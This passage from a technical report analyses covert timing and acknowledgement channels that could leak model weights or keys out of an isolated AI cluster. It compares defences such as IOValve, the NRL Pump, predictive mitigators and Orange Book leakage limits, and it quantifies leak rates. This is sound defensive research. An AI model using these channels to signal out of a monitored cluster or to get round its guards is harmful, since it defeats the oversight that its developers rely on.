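Random errors would be a worse remedy. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, studied a database that makes a change only if every user's program agrees, so a malicious program can send a bit by refusing. The system could disguise this by making programs refuse at random. With 15 users, their formulas give these results:

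| Chance that each program refuses at random | Leak per attempt | Average attempts per honest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 bits | 28 |

### Regular traffic in IOValve

A schedule is reliable only if software in the cluster can't slow down the machine that keeps it. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) reports that when software overloaded a server's memory, small network transfers from that memory took 8.75 microseconds instead of 6.06. Someone watching the network could read that difference as a signal.

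IOValve moves the network buffers to a data processing unit (DPU), a small separate computer on the network card with its own memory. Transfers from the DPU took 7.09 microseconds with the same overload on the server, compared with 7.04 without it. The DPU collects data from the server, encrypts it and sends packets of equal size at fixed intervals. When it has no data to send, it sends a dummy packet that looks the same to anyone watching the network.

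| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 models | 2.1 to 4.1% more time |
| Answering prompts in batches, at peak speed | 1.4% fewer tokens per second |
| Training a model for molecular simulation | 3.4% more time |
| Fine-tuning a model for molecular simulation | 5.1% more time |
| Moving data between servers, with no other work | 17 to 39% lower throughput |

The overhead is small for the first four jobs because they spend most of their time computing. The tests used only two servers, each with an old Nvidia P40 GPU. Faster GPUs would finish their calculations sooner and spend a larger share of their time communicating over the network, so the overhead in a modern cluster could be higher. Lee and colleagues also consider IOValve less suitable for chatbots, because prompts and answers vary unpredictably in length.

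IOValve is meant to stop an eavesdropper, such as a dishonest cloud company employee, and assumes the intended recipient is honest. An isolated cluster's developer can't assume that, because the recipient might be the thief's accomplice. Regular packets would protect the links between the cluster's machines, but the guard would still have to limit what the files contain. The Secure Gateway Device similarly combines fixed release times with separate rules for content.

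### Acknowledgements and the Pump

Data also has to enter the cluster, and its sender usually needs an acknowledgement that it arrived. Software inside can leak a bit by making the acknowledgement arrive early or late, even if it contains only the word "received". If a million messages a day enter the cluster, this could leak 125 KB a day. A data diode that only lets data in prevents this leak by blocking acknowledgements, but then the sender can't tell when to resend a lost message.

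The US Naval Research Laboratory designed a compromise called the Pump. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes it as a device that passes messages from a less secret network to a more secret one. It stores each message in a buffer, sends the acknowledgement itself and delivers the message later.

If the Pump acknowledged every message at once, a fast sender could fill the buffer. The Pump therefore waits for a random time before acknowledging each one, based on a moving average of how quickly the secret side has been responding. The secret side can still influence the average but no longer controls the timing of each acknowledgement. According to Moskowitz and Kang, this doesn't reduce performance when the two sides work at about the same speed.

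The Pump reduces the leak but does not end it. If the random delays have a maximum length, an attacker can keep sending information through them indefinitely at some rate. The Pump also protects only the return signal sent in response to incoming data, so a developer would need it in addition to the outbound guard.

### Predicting when outputs will be ready

A fixed schedule suits loss files, which are ready every minute, better than evaluation reports, which might take ten minutes or ten hours. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a more flexible method, in which a program called a mitigator delays outputs to limit how much information their timing can carry. The developer can set any limit, but a stricter one reduces performance more.

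A simple mitigator might start by predicting that an output will be ready every second. It holds early outputs until the next scheduled second, so the timing reveals nothing as long as the predictions are right. If no output is ready on time, the receiver notices the gap, and the mitigator doubles the interval for all later outputs.

The doubling limits how often the attacker can cause a gap. The first gap takes at least one second, the second at least two more, the third at least four more, and so on. In T seconds there can be at most log₂(T + 1) gaps, and each gap happens at one of at most T times or not at all. The timing can therefore carry at most

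[log₂(T + 1)]²

bits. That is about 269 bits in a day and 620 in a year. Without the mitigator, an attacker who could release or withhold an output every second could send 86,400 bits in a day.

The drawback is that after ten gaps, researchers get one output every 17 minutes instead of every second, whether an attacker or an accidental fault caused the gaps. The developer can reset the interval, but each reset gives the attacker another chance to send data.

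Wei, Harris and colleagues argue that predictive mitigation gives insufficient and uneven protection to general-purpose programs. They measured the share of secret inputs that still have the worst leakage after mitigation. The unevenness probably matters little for weights, because the thief needs billions of bits. It matters more for short secrets, and even the bound of 269 bits a day allows a 256-bit encryption key to leak within a day.

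### The Orange Book's limits

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), better known as the Orange Book, suggests limits on leakage from secure computers. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a covert channel's bandwidth "high" if it can carry more than 100 bits a second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It describes less than 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings. It also says that systems should, where possible, be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits a second.

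The table compares these rates with the example cluster's budget, which works out to 1,333 bits a second.

| Rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 158,000 years |
| 1 bit per second | 4.3 minutes | 15,800 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 158 years |
| 1,333 bits per second | 0.2 seconds | 12 years |

The budget is 13 times the rate that the Orange Book called high. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Orange Book's limits apply to each covert channel and the budget covers everything that leaves the cluster. But limits on single channels can be misleading. If each of the 1,000 runs had a covert channel of 1 bit a second, the channels could together leak 10.8 MB a day. The 1993 guide advises developers to consider such combinations, although the official criteria didn't require them to.

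The guide also argues that no specific policy justified the Orange Book's numbers and that the right limit depends on what the system protects. In its example, a computer holds 10,000 satellite pictures of crops and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits a second. An attacker could take 18 pictures an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, which the guide calls a negligible threat.

In its other example, a computer creates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second could leak a key in less than 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second. The acceptable rate for the pictures is five million times higher.

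NIST's current catalogue also allows this kind of judgment. Under its control *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, organizations are to look for possible storage and timing channels and estimate the maximum bandwidth of each.

### Why a slow leak can be tolerable for weights

Model weights resemble the satellite pictures more than the keys, because a small part is of little use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for tolerating a few kilobits a second of hidden communication. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. At 5 kilobits a second, stealing it would take

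70 × 10⁹ × 8 / 5,000 = 112 million seconds

or about 3.5 years.

MIRI argues that accepting some leakage makes it much cheaper to defend against physical channels such as radio, sound and power lines. It estimated that the parts for its example defense would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. The estimate comes from a three-week research project, and nobody has built the complete system.

The 3.5-year figure also depends on the thief not compressing the weights. If 1.15 bits per weight were enough, as in the most successful test by Brown and colleagues, the theft would take about six months. Stealing the 62.5 GB compressed version of the example cluster's larger model would take 3.2 years at the same rate.

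MIRI's setting also differs from theft because it involves a country that has agreed to inspections and loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once. A thief who already has the weights may not care about getting caught afterward, so a developer can't rely on deterrence to justify a higher rate.

### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang object to judging a leak by its long-term rate alone. They describe a channel whose first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second two ticks, the third four and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate keeps falling toward zero, but it still delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. Another channel might send 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterward. Its capacity is also zero, but it could leak an entire 100-bit secret.

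They therefore proposed using a small message criterion together with capacity. The developer specifies how long a message to tolerate, sent in how much time and how accurately. Accuracy matters because an attacker may not need the whole message. With 216 bits of a 256-bit key, the attacker could find the other 40 by trying about a trillion combinations, which is practical for a computer.

If a developer wants to keep such a key safe for 90 days, even a limit of 216 bits over that time, or 2.4 bits a day, would be too high. Yet the guard couldn't report a single ten-byte record a day within that limit.
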